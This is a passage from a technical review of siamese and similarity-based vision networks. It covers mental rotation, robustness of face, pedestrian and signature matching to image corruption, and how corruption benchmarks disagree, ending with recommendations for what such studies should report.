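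Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, trained siamese networks on a mental rotation task, using three sizes of ResNet and two transformers as the branches. A small classifier compared the two outputs. After training on 1,024 pairs rotated only in the image plane, the networks judged new figures accurately. After training on 2,048 pairs rotated in depth, they were close to 100% accurate on the training figures, even from new angles, but fell to chance on new figures. Gradually widening the range of angles during training didn't help one of the networks at large angles. People in the same study were 91% accurate when they couldn't turn the figures.

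The networks had apparently learned what each training figure looks like from all sides, but this did not help with figures outside the training set. A test using only the training figures would not have revealed the failure.

Khazoum and colleagues also built a system that succeeded. It turns each image into a three-dimensional representation, describes the figure as a sequence of steps such as "up" or "left", and compares the two descriptions. It can then rotate one representation and compare again. The full system was 96% accurate on new figures, and a version without the rotation step reached 97%. That version processes each image separately with the same weights before comparing the results, so it has the structure of a siamese network. It had far more help than the plain siamese networks, including 201,600 training images labelled with the correct sequence of steps, so the comparison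 between them is uneven. The result still shows that comparing two separate descriptions is enough if the descriptions are good.

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested whether the internal features of large pretrained networks can already be used to tell a rotated object from its mirror image. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small siamese classifier on the features. The classifier passed the two feature vectors from each pair of images through the same layers, then used the absolute differences between the outputs to classify the pair as "same object" or "mirror image". They repeated this for every layer of each network, with 20,000 pairs per task.

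In the easiest version of the cube task, the two views were from the same height, and every network had at least one layer that performed above chance. Accuracy fell as the difference in height increased. When the viewing angle could change freely, only the largest version of DINOv3, a network trained on 1.7 billion images without labels, showed any ability, and only in one or two layers. Scenes with pieces of fruit also became harder as the objects hid more of one another.

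The easiest version resembles the condition in which the siamese networks of Khazoum and colleagues failed. Pretrained features may explain the difference in results, but Mason and colleagues also had about ten times as many pairs. Their figures had only five to nine cubes, so many shapes probably recurred, and some may have appeared in both training and test pairs. Khazoum and colleagues kept the test figures separate from the training figures.

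The middle layers usually did better than the last one, which most systems use as the embedding. One likely reason is that pretraining often teaches networks to ignore the differences that matter here. Most of the tested networks had been trained to treat horizontally flipped images like the originals. But a flipped picture of a cube figure is also a picture of the figure's mirror image, so a network that fully ignored both flips and changes of viewpoint would call every mirror pair "same".

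### Is the relation missing, or the features?

These failures may mean that the networks lack an abstract relation of sameness and have only learned to compare familiar patterns. Puebla and another researcher, Firestone, told Nautilus that convolutional networks lack a basic reasoning ability that more data or better training can't supply. Funke, whose work showed that such networks can learn the task in a single style, agreed that the tested networks had not generalised the concept but warned against concluding that they cannot.

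The other reading is that the networks can compare things, but their features don't capture the differences that matter in a new style. Results from Gupta and colleagues and from Tartaglini and colleagues favour this reading. Changing only the training procedure or the training images made networks succeed on many styles where they had failed, which would not have happened if their architecture could not represent sameness.

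A siamese network that compares embeddings by distance must classify two identical images as "same" in any style, because the distance between them is always zero. If it makes errors when judging whether shapes in a new style are identical, those errors must be false matches, caused by features that place different shapes too close together. The guarantee weakens if the shapes sit at different positions within their images, and it disappears if a trained classifier replaces the distance, as in the rotation experiments.

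With rotation, even a genuine pair consists of two different images, so the features have to capture what the two views share. In the tests described earlier, five face networks matched frontal views to profiles of unfamiliar people with 92% to 95% accuracy. They had been trained on many other faces at different angles, whereas the siamese networks in the cube experiment had only 200 figures to learn from. Face networks also don't have to tell people from their mirror images.

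The second reading is weak because it can explain any failure after the fact, since any style that causes errors would be said to have lacked suitable features. It is more informative when the same gap keeps appearing. Bent lines, arrows and scrambled shapes were difficult in both the 2022 and the 2025 experiments. In all three styles, the "different" shapes have most of the same parts in a different arrangement, as do the mirrored cube figures.

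In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness by measuring how similar the embeddings of two images were in 15 pretrained networks, without training any comparison. People notice a change in how an object's parts relate to each other more than a change that only shifts their positions, but the networks' similarities did not show this pattern. The missing relation may therefore be the one between the parts of each object. A siamese network can compare two embeddings correctly and still confuse two shapes if neither embedding records how the parts fit together.

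## What makes these networks more robust?

Methods for improving robustness can change how the network is trained, the network itself, the input image or the decision made after the comparison. Changes to training have the best-documented gains, but even with them, pedestrian search performs far worse on corrupted images than on clean ones. Several methods also make the network perform worse on clean images.

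### Training on altered images

Training on damaged images is the obvious remedy, but a test that uses the same kinds of damage then no longer measures how the network copes with unfamiliar corruption. AugMix, a method from 2020, gets around this with simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels. It passes the image x through three short random chains of operations, averages the results x₁, x₂ and x₃ with random weights, and blends the average with the original:

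x_mixed = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

The weights w add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the result close enough to the original that the label stays correct.

Chen and colleagues compared AugMix with other ways of altering the training images. These are the mAPs on Market-1501:

| Training images | Clean | Probe corrupted | Gallery corrupted | Both corrupted |
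|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.76% | 34.45% | 33.54% | 14.31% |
| AutoAugment | 80.18% | 31.87% | 35.22% | 10.55% |
| AugMix | 77.16% | 43.46% | 41.32% | 22.47% |
| AugMix and random erasing | 83.40% | 48.08% | 47.46% | 24.32% |
| AugMix and soft random erasing | 83.48% | 50.33% | 49.54% | 26.66% |

AugMix raised the mAP by more than half when both sides were corrupted and lowered it by only 0.6 points on clean images. Altering the training images doesn't always help, though. AutoAugment, which also applies combinations of simple operations, improved the result on clean images but worsened it when both sides were corrupted.

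Random erasing replaces a random rectangle of the image with random pixels, so that the network can't rely on any one part of a person. Chen and colleagues write that robustness to corruption falls as erasing becomes more frequent, but in their table, erasing improves every result when the network also trains with AugMix. Their default ResNet-50, which trained with erasing half the time, scored 85.06% on clean images and 8.50% with both sides corrupted. The standard network in the table, which appears to have trained without erasing, scored 77.76% and 14.31%. Erasing alone seems to help on clean images and hurt on corrupted ones, and AugMix seems to remove the harm. This explanation is tentative because the two runs may differ in other ways.

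Soft random erasing keeps some of the original pixels inside the erased rectangle. It did slightly better than ordinary random erasing on clean images and clearly better on corrupted ones.

A consistency loss goes a step further and penalises the network if its answer changes when the image does. During training, the network has a classifier that gives each person in the training set a probability. Let p₀ be the probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ those for two altered copies, and M the average of the three. The loss is

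L = ⅓ · (KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are only two people, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for each copy. M is then 0.7, and the loss is about 0.054. It falls to zero if all three probabilities are equal, even if they are equally wrong, so the network still needs its usual identity loss.

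In the tests by Chen and colleagues, this loss mainly helped on clean images. Adding it to their other changes raised clean mAP from 82.93% to 84.04%. With both sides corrupted, mAP rose only from 27.59% to 28.03%, and Rank-1 fell from 57.37% to 55.57%.

Remedies tuned on artificial corruption may also help with real changes of camera and scene. Chen and colleagues took networks trained on Market-1501 and tested them on the uncorrupted photographs of MSMT17. Across methods, performance on MSMT17 had a correlation of 0.97 with mAP on corrupted Market-1501 images but only 0.22 with mAP on clean ones. However, a correlation between methods doesn't prove that improving a network's results on corrupted images will improve its results on MSMT17.

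Changing the style of the training images can also help. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, trained image classifiers on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. Earlier researchers had attributed the benefit of such training to classifiers relying more on shape and less on texture. To test this, Mummadi and colleagues also trained classifiers on edge maps, which keep an object's outline and discard its texture. These classifiers relied more on shape but weren't consistently more robust to corruption. The most robust classifiers were trained on an equal blend of the original photograph and a repainted edge map, and they relied much less on shape than those trained on repainted edge maps alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from variety of style. The experiments used 20 classes of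 object and no image pairs, so the size of the benefit for a siamese network is unknown.

### Margins that depend on image quality

ArcFace applies the same margin to every training image. That is a problem if an image is too blurry to identify, because the network can then reduce its loss only by learning something irrelevant, such as the background. AdaFace varies the margin with the length of the embedding, which Kim, Jain and Liu use as a rough measure of quality. If q runs from −1 for short embeddings to 1 for long ones, AdaFace replaces cos θ for the correct person with

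cos(θ − mq) − m(q + 1).

For the poorest images, the margin function is cos(θ + m), as in ArcFace, which gives relatively little weight to images far from the correct centre. For the best images, it is cos(θ − m) − 2m, which gives more weight to images far from that centre. The network therefore learns from a difficult image mainly when the image looks good enough to identify.

AdaFace showed no visible loss of accuracy on clean images, where it was the most accurate network Kang and colleagues tested. They attribute AdaFace's robustness to its adaptive margin, but in their main results ArcFace, which uses a fixed margin, did almost as well on corrupted pairs. A network of AdaFace's size and type trained with the ArcFace loss averaged about two points lower than AdaFace, but the two may have had different training data.

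### Normalisation

Batch normalisation uses means and variances recorded during training, which may not fit a corrupted image. Instance normalisation calculates them from each image, separately for each channel. If fog halves every value in a channel and adds a constant, the mean and standard deviation change accordingly, and the normalised signal stays the same. Noise doesn't cancel out in this way because it changes each position differently.

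The "ibn" networks combine instance and batch normalisation. In the person re-identification tests, switching ResNet-50 to this design raised mAP from 26.42% to 36.77% with a corrupted probe and from 27.00% to 35.78% with a corrupted gallery. mAP on clean images also rose slightly. Extra depth made almost no difference. With both the probe and the gallery corrupted, a 101-layer version scored 13.96%, compared with 13.90% for the 50-layer one.

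Taking embeddings from a different point in the network can also help, and needs no retraining. Many re-identification networks have a batch-normalisation layer between the embedding and the classifier used in training, and a system can take its embeddings from before or after that layer. Chen and colleagues found that taking them from before the layer raised mAP from 15.26% to 18.16% when both sides were corrupted, but lowered clean mAP from 85.52% to 79.58%. They suggest that the layer's recorded values don't suit corrupted images. If every search were either entirely clean or corrupted on both sides, the change would raise average mAP only if more than about two thirds of searches were corrupted.

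Combining this change with others largely removed the drop in clean mAP. Adding soft random erasing brought clean mAP back to 84.74% and raised corrupted mAP to 25.98%. The final system, called CIL, also pastes blocks of an image elsewhere in the same image during training and uses the consistency loss. Its mAP was 12.8 points higher than the starting network's with both sides corrupted and 1.5 points lower on clean images. Its corrupted mAP of 28.03% is still only a third of its clean mAP. On CUHK03, CIL outperformed the established method AGW on both clean images (65.16% against 62.25%) and corrupted ones (16.33% against 3.45%), so greater robustness doesn't always reduce performance on clean images.

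Mummadi and colleagues found another sign that normalisation matters. After rescaling a signal, a normalisation layer multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. Retraining only these numbers on corrupted images made a classifier considerably more robust. They conclude that ordinary training already produces features that withstand corruption but gives them little weight.

### Repairing the image first

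Restoration software tries to undo the damage before the image reaches the network. Kang and colleagues tested three restorers for faces, each built on a different kind of generative model. The table gives the change in LFW accuracy in percentage points, averaged over their 19 networks:

| Corruption | GFPGAN | CodeFormer | DiffBIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +20.7 | +22.3 | +18.0 |
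| Gaussian noise | +8.9 | +8.2 | +4.0 |
| Motion blur | −0.2 | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| Defocus blur | −1.3 | −2.8 | −7.6 |
| Random occlusion | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Low contrast | −1.6 | −2.2 | −10.5 |
| All 20 corruptions | +2.6 | +2.3 | 0.0 |

Restoration helped a great deal against noise but little against other corruptions. On average, it worsened performance under defocus blur, although it is partly meant to sharpen blurred faces. A generative restorer fills in plausible detail that may belong to a different face.

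Restoring the corrupted images helped weak networks most. GFPGAN raised SphereFace's score by 7.8 points on average but lowered AdaFace's by 2.1. On defocus blur, DiffBIR lowered AdaFace's score by 18.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that AdaFace is already robust to much of the damage, so the distortions introduced by restoration outweigh the benefit.

These changes can't be added to the average accuracies reported earlier, because TopoFR's gain of 30.0 points against salt-and-pepper noise with GFPGAN would lift its five-level average from 70.7% to more than 100%. The restoration results probably come from a single severity level, but the paper doesn't specify which. It also gives no results for restored clean images. GFPGAN may reduce accuracy on those only slightly, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on faces with shifted colours, which are almost as easy as clean ones.

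Defences against adversarial attacks helped even less. Reducing the number of brightness levels changed one network's average on corrupted pairs from 91.17% to 91.19%. Compressing the image as a JPEG lowered it to 90.93%, and randomly resizing and padding the image lowered it to 90.71%. None of the three lowered the score on clean pairs by more than 0.05 points.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, did not protect these networks against ordinary corruption and made them less accurate. The best of seven adversarially trained networks scored 94.92% on clean pairs and 82.80% on corrupted ones, while an ordinary network with the same loss function scored 99.67% and 93.30%. Corruption therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points for the adversarially trained network, compared with about 6 for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network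 was only about 60% accurate with low contrast or fog.

Signature matching is a clearer example of when repair is worthwhile. In *Fully-Automatic Pipeline for Document Signature Analysis to Detect Money Laundering Activities*, Woodruff, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) extracted signatures from scanned British company documents, where stamps, printed text and form lines often cover them. They cleaned the images with a CycleGAN, in which one network learns to turn an obscured signature into a clean one and another learns to turn it back. Training penalises any difference between the original image and the result of this round trip, which discourages the first network from inventing a new signature. A siamese network then compared the cleaned images.

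Cleaning the images lowered the siamese network's accuracy on signatures that were already clean, but without it, signatures that regularly had something printed over them were almost impossible to match. Woodruff and colleagues accept the lower average accuracy because they expect the obscured signatures to matter most to investigators. Cleaning an image only when a detector finds a stamp or text on it might avoid much of the loss, but they didn't test this.

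### Refusing poor images

A system can also decline to compare a poor image, as Deng, Xiong and colleagues' system does when it returns "unsure". *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter on faces from surveillance video of about 600 volunteers in Dubai. The filter assesses image quality from the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. ArcFace then compared the remaining images with a good reference photograph at a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5. Filtering raised the average similarity of genuine pairs from 0.66 to 0.76 and reportedly cut the false non-match rate from 13.19% to 0.04%.

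The filter doesn't make any pair more similar, so at a fixed threshold it can only remove false non-matches from the count, not turn them into matches. It must have discarded at least 13% of the genuine images to produce the reported drop, but Ibrahim and colleagues report neither the share discarded nor the false matches. Discarding images does little harm in a video if a better frame follows a second later, but if the only photograph available is discarded, the system can't give a result.

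The 0.04% figure is doubtful. The accuracies reported for the quality filter all fit a test set of 90 images, in which one false non-match would be more than 1%. Unless the verification test was much larger, 0.04 may be a fraction, meaning 4%, which would still be a large improvement.

The "high quality" labels depended on pose and the person's distance from the camera. Landmark positions also contain almost no information about noise or compression, so this filter could pass a very noisy frontal face.

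### Agreement instead of a threshold

Corruption shifts similarity scores, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* avoids the threshold by running each search with ten copies of AdaFace that have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If all ten rank the same person first, the system classifies the person in the probe as enrolled in the gallery, and otherwise as not enrolled.

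The idea is that a true match should come first in every copy, while someone who isn't in the gallery will resemble different people in different copies. These are the results for the gallery with two images of each of 12,926 people:

| Probe | Accuracy, refitted threshold | Accuracy, agreement | Success rate for people in the gallery, agreement | Success rate for others, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
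| Original | 99.8% | 96.9% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Blurred, σ = 4 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 64.8% | 65.7% | 33.0% | 98.4% |

On damaged probes, agreement between the copies worked as well as a threshold refitted to each condition and far better than a fixed threshold. When the copies agreed on a match for someone who was in the gallery, the match was correct in at least 97% of cases.

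The loss of performance on clean probes is larger than the accuracies show. For 6.1% of people who weren't in the gallery, all ten copies chose the same wrong person, compared with an error rate of 0.2% with a threshold. These errors must come from lookalikes that all ten copies rank first. The paper attributes them to disagreement between the copies, but disagreement gives the right answer for someone who isn't enrolled.

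Using more copies reduces false matches but can also lower the success rate for enrolled people. In a gallery with one image per person, two copies wrongly agreed on 35.2% of clean probes of people who weren't enrolled, compared with 5.7% for ten copies. But at 14 × 14 pixels, going from two copies to ten cut the success rate for enrolled people from 51.9% to 27.7%. Ten copies also need ten times as much computation per embedding as one.

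All the probes were artificially damaged mugshots of Black men. A much larger gallery would also contain more lookalikes. A system could perhaps use a threshold for good probes and agreement for poor ones to keep the advantage of each, but the study didn't test this.

### Vision-language models as verifiers

A general vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. Kang and colleagues gave four such models pairs of corrupted face images and asked them to answer 1 if both images showed the same person and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time, and Qwen-VL-Plus was right 87.76% of the time. Two small open models, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5, scored 52.04% and 50.00% because they almost always answered 0.

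The paper doesn't state the number of pairs, but all four percentages fit 98 pairs or a multiple of 98. If there were 98, GPT-4o-mini made one mistake, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 94% to almost 100%, which includes AdaFace's 95.20%. The severity of the corruptions is also unclear, so the two figures may not describe equally hard pairs. LFW consists of web photographs of public figures, and a model trained on web images may recognise some of these people without comparing the two faces.

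All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable in general. On *PURE* (2026), an identity-matching benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.00%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.68% and Claude Opus 5 75.73%, and the best open model, Kimi K3, scored 73.07%. These scores don't separate clean from corrupted images, but they show that matching identities was still difficult for strong models in 2026.

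*Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested whether models could match a car seen from the front with one of at least three cars seen from behind. The best of seven vision-language models was right in 76.6% of 500 cases. SigLIP2, a pretrained network that compares embeddings, reached 74.0% without further training, and the difference was not statistically clear. Human participants were substantially more reliable than either. Letting a model reason before it answered improved its accuracy in every condition tested. However, a change of view is not a corruption, and a model that copes with one may not cope with the other.

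Most of these tests put several images into one model, which takes a lot of computation when the gallery is large. *Zero-Shot Semantic Re-Identification for Autonomous Driving* (Borges, Abreu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a model to describe each road user in words and then matched the descriptions, with results comparable to a trained convolutional network's. Like a siamese network, this system processes each image once and compares the results. A description such as "red van with a roof rack" might stay the same under noise that shifts an embedding, but heavy fog could hide both the colour and the roof rack from the model.

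A yes-or-no answer also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* instead has the model give a similarity score between 0 and 1, and averages the score over all pairs of images of the two people. A tester could then set a threshold on clean pairs and measure both error rates on corrupted pairs, as with any siamese network.

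## Why do benchmarks disagree, and what should a report of failure contain?

Loss of contrast is nearly harmless in one face benchmark, costs many networks 10 points or more in another, and is among the worst corruptions for pedestrian search. To see why, it helps to compare how the main benchmarks were set up:

| | Grm and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
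|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 6,000 face pairs from LFW | Face pairs from LFW, CFP-FP and YTF | Five pedestrian datasets | 193 drone videos |
| Side corrupted | Probe | Not stated, probably both | Probe, gallery or both | Every frame, including the template |
| Threshold | Refitted for each of ten groups of pairs | Not stated for open-source networks; best one per dataset for commercial services | None needed for ranking | None; the highest-scoring location wins |
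| Metric | Accuracy | Accuracy | mAP, Rank-1, mINP | Success, precision |
| Severities | One result per strength, no average | Mean of five levels, then of 20 corruptions | Random type and level for each image, mean of ten runs (three for MSMT17) | Mean of three levels and 18 corruptions |
| Rejected images | Not stated | Separate rates for the services; the open-source networks received finished crops | None; the search ranks every image | Not stated |

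Neither face benchmark reports false matches and false non-matches separately, so a reader can't tell whether a gate with a bad camera would reject legitimate travellers or admit impostors.

### The disagreement over contrast

In Kang and colleagues' tests, 12 of the 19 open-source networks lost between 10 and 15 points of accuracy to low contrast. That is an average over five settings, and the settings differ enormously:

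| Contrast kept | Mean accuracy of the 19 networks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% | |
| 40% | 99.2% | 0.2 |
| 30% | 99.0% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 98.2% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 87.6% | 11.8 |
| 5% | 62.0% | 37.4 |

If the benchmark had stopped at 20%, the average loss would have been 0.6 points, and contrast would have looked harmless.

Grm and colleagues support their milder verdict with accuracies measured at just under 40% of the original contrast. That is close to the mildest setting in the newer benchmark, where no network lost more than 0.8 points, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Grm and colleagues also tested contrast as low as 3%, but they plot those results without giving numbers. If they spaced their 15 settings evenly, only two were below 10%.

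Some real disagreement may remain at the lowest contrasts, where results could depend on both which images are corrupted and how the threshold is set. If both images lose nearly all their contrast, their embeddings may move closer together, as in the toy model. A network using a threshold set on clean pairs would then label every pair "same" and score exactly 50%. Eight of the 19 networks scored below 55% at the strongest setting, and refitting the threshold might have improved some of those scores.

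Kang and colleagues did choose the best threshold for the commercial services. Tencent's service rejected 4.6% of the low-contrast samples and was right on 99.3% of the rest. Even with rejections counted as errors, it scored 94.8%, higher than 16 of the 19 open-source networks. The threshold may be part of the reason, but the service may also correct the contrast before comparing faces.

The pedestrian results need a different explanation. Chen et al. and Kang et al. both take their contrast settings from ImageNet-C, so the range of severities should be about the same, yet the order of the corruptions is reversed. Face networks averaged 89.2% with low contrast and 83.6% with Gaussian noise, while CIL, the corruption-resistant pedestrian network, had an mAP of 19.3% with low contrast and 31.4% with Gaussian noise.

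The choice of metric explains why pedestrian losses look larger in general, but not why contrast is one of the most damaging corruptions. Of the 20 corruptions, CIL performs worst on contrast by Rank-1 and second worst by mAP and mINP. The most likely cause is therefore the task, which relies on the colour of clothing. However, the results by corruption type come only from CIL, whose training may have helped more against noise than against low contrast.

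For the drone trackers, low contrast was an average sort of problem. It reduced success by 17.7%, slightly less than Gaussian noise did.

### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

For the face networks, the correlation of 0.77 between clean and corrupted accuracy on LFW could understate the relationship, because the clean scores are so close together. Six of the networks made between 10 and 18 mistakes on 6,000 clean pairs. Differences that small are partly due to chance, which weakens the correlation.

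The clean scores are close together, but this is a minor problem here. Without the two weakest networks, they span only 0.7 points but still have a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy at severity level 1. The correlation falls to 0.51 at level 5. Since the same scores correlate strongly with accuracy at level 1, the weaker correlation at level 5 must come mostly from the corruption.

The pedestrian results follow a similar pattern. Clean mAPs on Market-1501 are widely spread, from 79% to 92%. Their correlation with corrupted mAP is about 0.5 when only the probe is corrupted and 0.3 when both the probe and gallery are. In the second case, the corrupted scores are close together, with every method except TransReID between 6.6% and 14.8%. With 20 methods, an observed correlation of 0.3 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7.

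The relation between clean and corrupted performance is clearest in tracking. Across the 12 trackers that Liu and colleagues tested, clean and corrupted success have a correlation of 0.94, and they too note that better trackers tend to stay better. Under corruption, these trackers kept about three quarters of their clean success on average, whereas the pedestrian methods kept about an eighth of their mAP when both sides were corrupted. Clean performance seems to be a fair guide to corrupted performance until the damage becomes severe.

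The face benchmark's correlation of 0.98 for changes of appearance is weak evidence about which networks best handle an older face or a turned head. Much of the drop in scores seems to come from the image generator and is nearly the same for every network. If every network lost exactly three points, the correlation would be 1 whatever the edit did.

### Does artificial corruption predict natural change?

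Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between results on corrupted Market-1501 images and results on MSMT17. They contrast this with work by Taori and colleagues on image classifiers, which found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural changes only weakly, if at all.

The 0.97 correlation comes from one pair of datasets, tested in one direction. The paper doesn't state how many methods it covers. With 20 independent methods, the 95% interval would run from about 0.92 to 0.99, but with only five, the lower bound would drop to about 0.61.

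A single method could also explain much of the correlation. TransReID is so far ahead of the others that it accounts for 77% of the variance in corrupted mAP among the 20 methods with published results. If it was in the comparison and also did well on MSMT17, the correlation would be high even if the other methods followed no clear pattern. Recalculating the correlation without TransReID would easily test this. Clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the correlation, since it was only weakly correlated with performance on MSMT17.

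Robustness to artificial corruptions may be more closely linked to robustness to natural changes for images of pedestrians than for images of objects. Market-1501 comes from six cameras and MSMT17 from 15 others, and a change of camera alters brightness, contrast and colour much as the artificial corruptions do. Natural changes in photographs of objects may instead involve unfamiliar backgrounds or unusual examples, which filters don't imitate.

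The face results allow a rough version of the same test. Across the five networks compared earlier, accuracy on the original YTF frames, which are often blurry, correlates at 0.75 with accuracy on corrupted LFW pairs and at 0.68 with accuracy on clean ones. Five networks are far too few to establish that these correlations differ. The 0.97 is therefore promising for one kind of task, but it may not carry over to faces or signatures.

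### Which corruptions go into the average?

An average over 20 corruptions depends on which 20 someone picked. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a way to measure how far two corruptions test the same thing. They train one network on clean images only (m₀), one partly on images with corruption 1 (m₁) and one partly on images with corruption 2 (m₂). R₂(m₁) is the share of its clean accuracy that m₁ keeps under corruption 2, and so on. The score is

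O = ½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ],

with negative results set to 0. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the right one.

Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy under corruption 1 and 50% under corruption 2. Training on corruption 1 raises these figures to 80% and 70%, and training on corruption 2 instead raises them to 60% and 90%. The first fraction is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the second is (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Two identical corruptions score 1.

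Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using classifiers with 100 object classes. Two architectures gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped heavily, and corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped considerably.

Overlap among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions skews the benchmark's results. Four classifiers known for their robustness had corruption errors 10 to 22 points lower than a standard network's on the eight corruptions that overlapped most, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven. ImageNet-C also doesn't cover some corruptions. Laugros and colleagues found that two corruptions, a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it, overlapped with none of the 15. Three of the four robust classifiers did worse than the standard network on both.

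Noise has a large weight in the face benchmark too, since five of its 20 corruptions are kinds of noise. Across the 19 networks, accuracies with Gaussian noise and shot noise have a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73 for Gaussian noise and random occlusion. Counting the five noises as a single corruption changes the comparison between networks:

| Network | Average of 20 corruptions | Noises counted as one | Noises left out |
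|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 95.2% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| ArcFace | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| TopoFR | 92.5% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| FaceNet | 92.5% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| ShuffleNet | 88.8% | 92.7% | 94.0% |

TopoFR and FaceNet are tied in the original average, but TopoFR leads by a point when the noise types are counted as a single corruption. Leaving noise out of the average also puts TopoFR ahead of ArcFace. The best average depends on the application. Cameras in a dim corridor produce a lot of noise, so their operator might want noise to dominate the average, while someone checking passport scans might leave it out.

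The choice of corruptions can also affect advice about training. Chen and colleagues warn against frequent random erasing, but none of their 20 corruptions puts a solid object in front of the person, which is the kind of damage that erasing imitates. Models trained with frequent erasing might have done better on a benchmark that included occlusion.

### What to report

The most useful thing a study could publish is the similarity score of every pair, clean and corrupted. For 100 corrupted versions of LFW that is 600,000 numbers per network, or about 2.4 megabytes. With those scores, anyone could refit the threshold at 5% contrast and find out whether the networks near 50% had really lost the ability to tell people apart. For its failures to be comparable with those in other studies, a report also needs:

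- a list of the test pairs, the number of people in them, and any overlap with the people in the training data;
- the order of detection, alignment, resizing and corruption, and the size of the image in pixels when the corruption is applied;
- the formula or software version for each corruption, its setting at each severity level, the random seed, and any corruptions that the network met in training;
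- the side corrupted and, for two-sided corruption, whether the images share the type, the severity and the random pattern;
- both error rates at a threshold fixed on clean pairs, and again at one refitted to the same false match rate on corrupted pairs;
- for a search, the gallery size, the number of images per person, and Rank-1, mAP and mINP together;
- the result for each corruption at each severity level, next to the clean result, and the weights behind any average;
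- the number of rejected genuine and impostor pairs, and how the totals count them;
- the uncertainty from the choice of people and from retraining the network, as well as from the random corruptions;
- the number of pairs that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because a pair that the network already misjudged when clean is not a failure caused by corruption.
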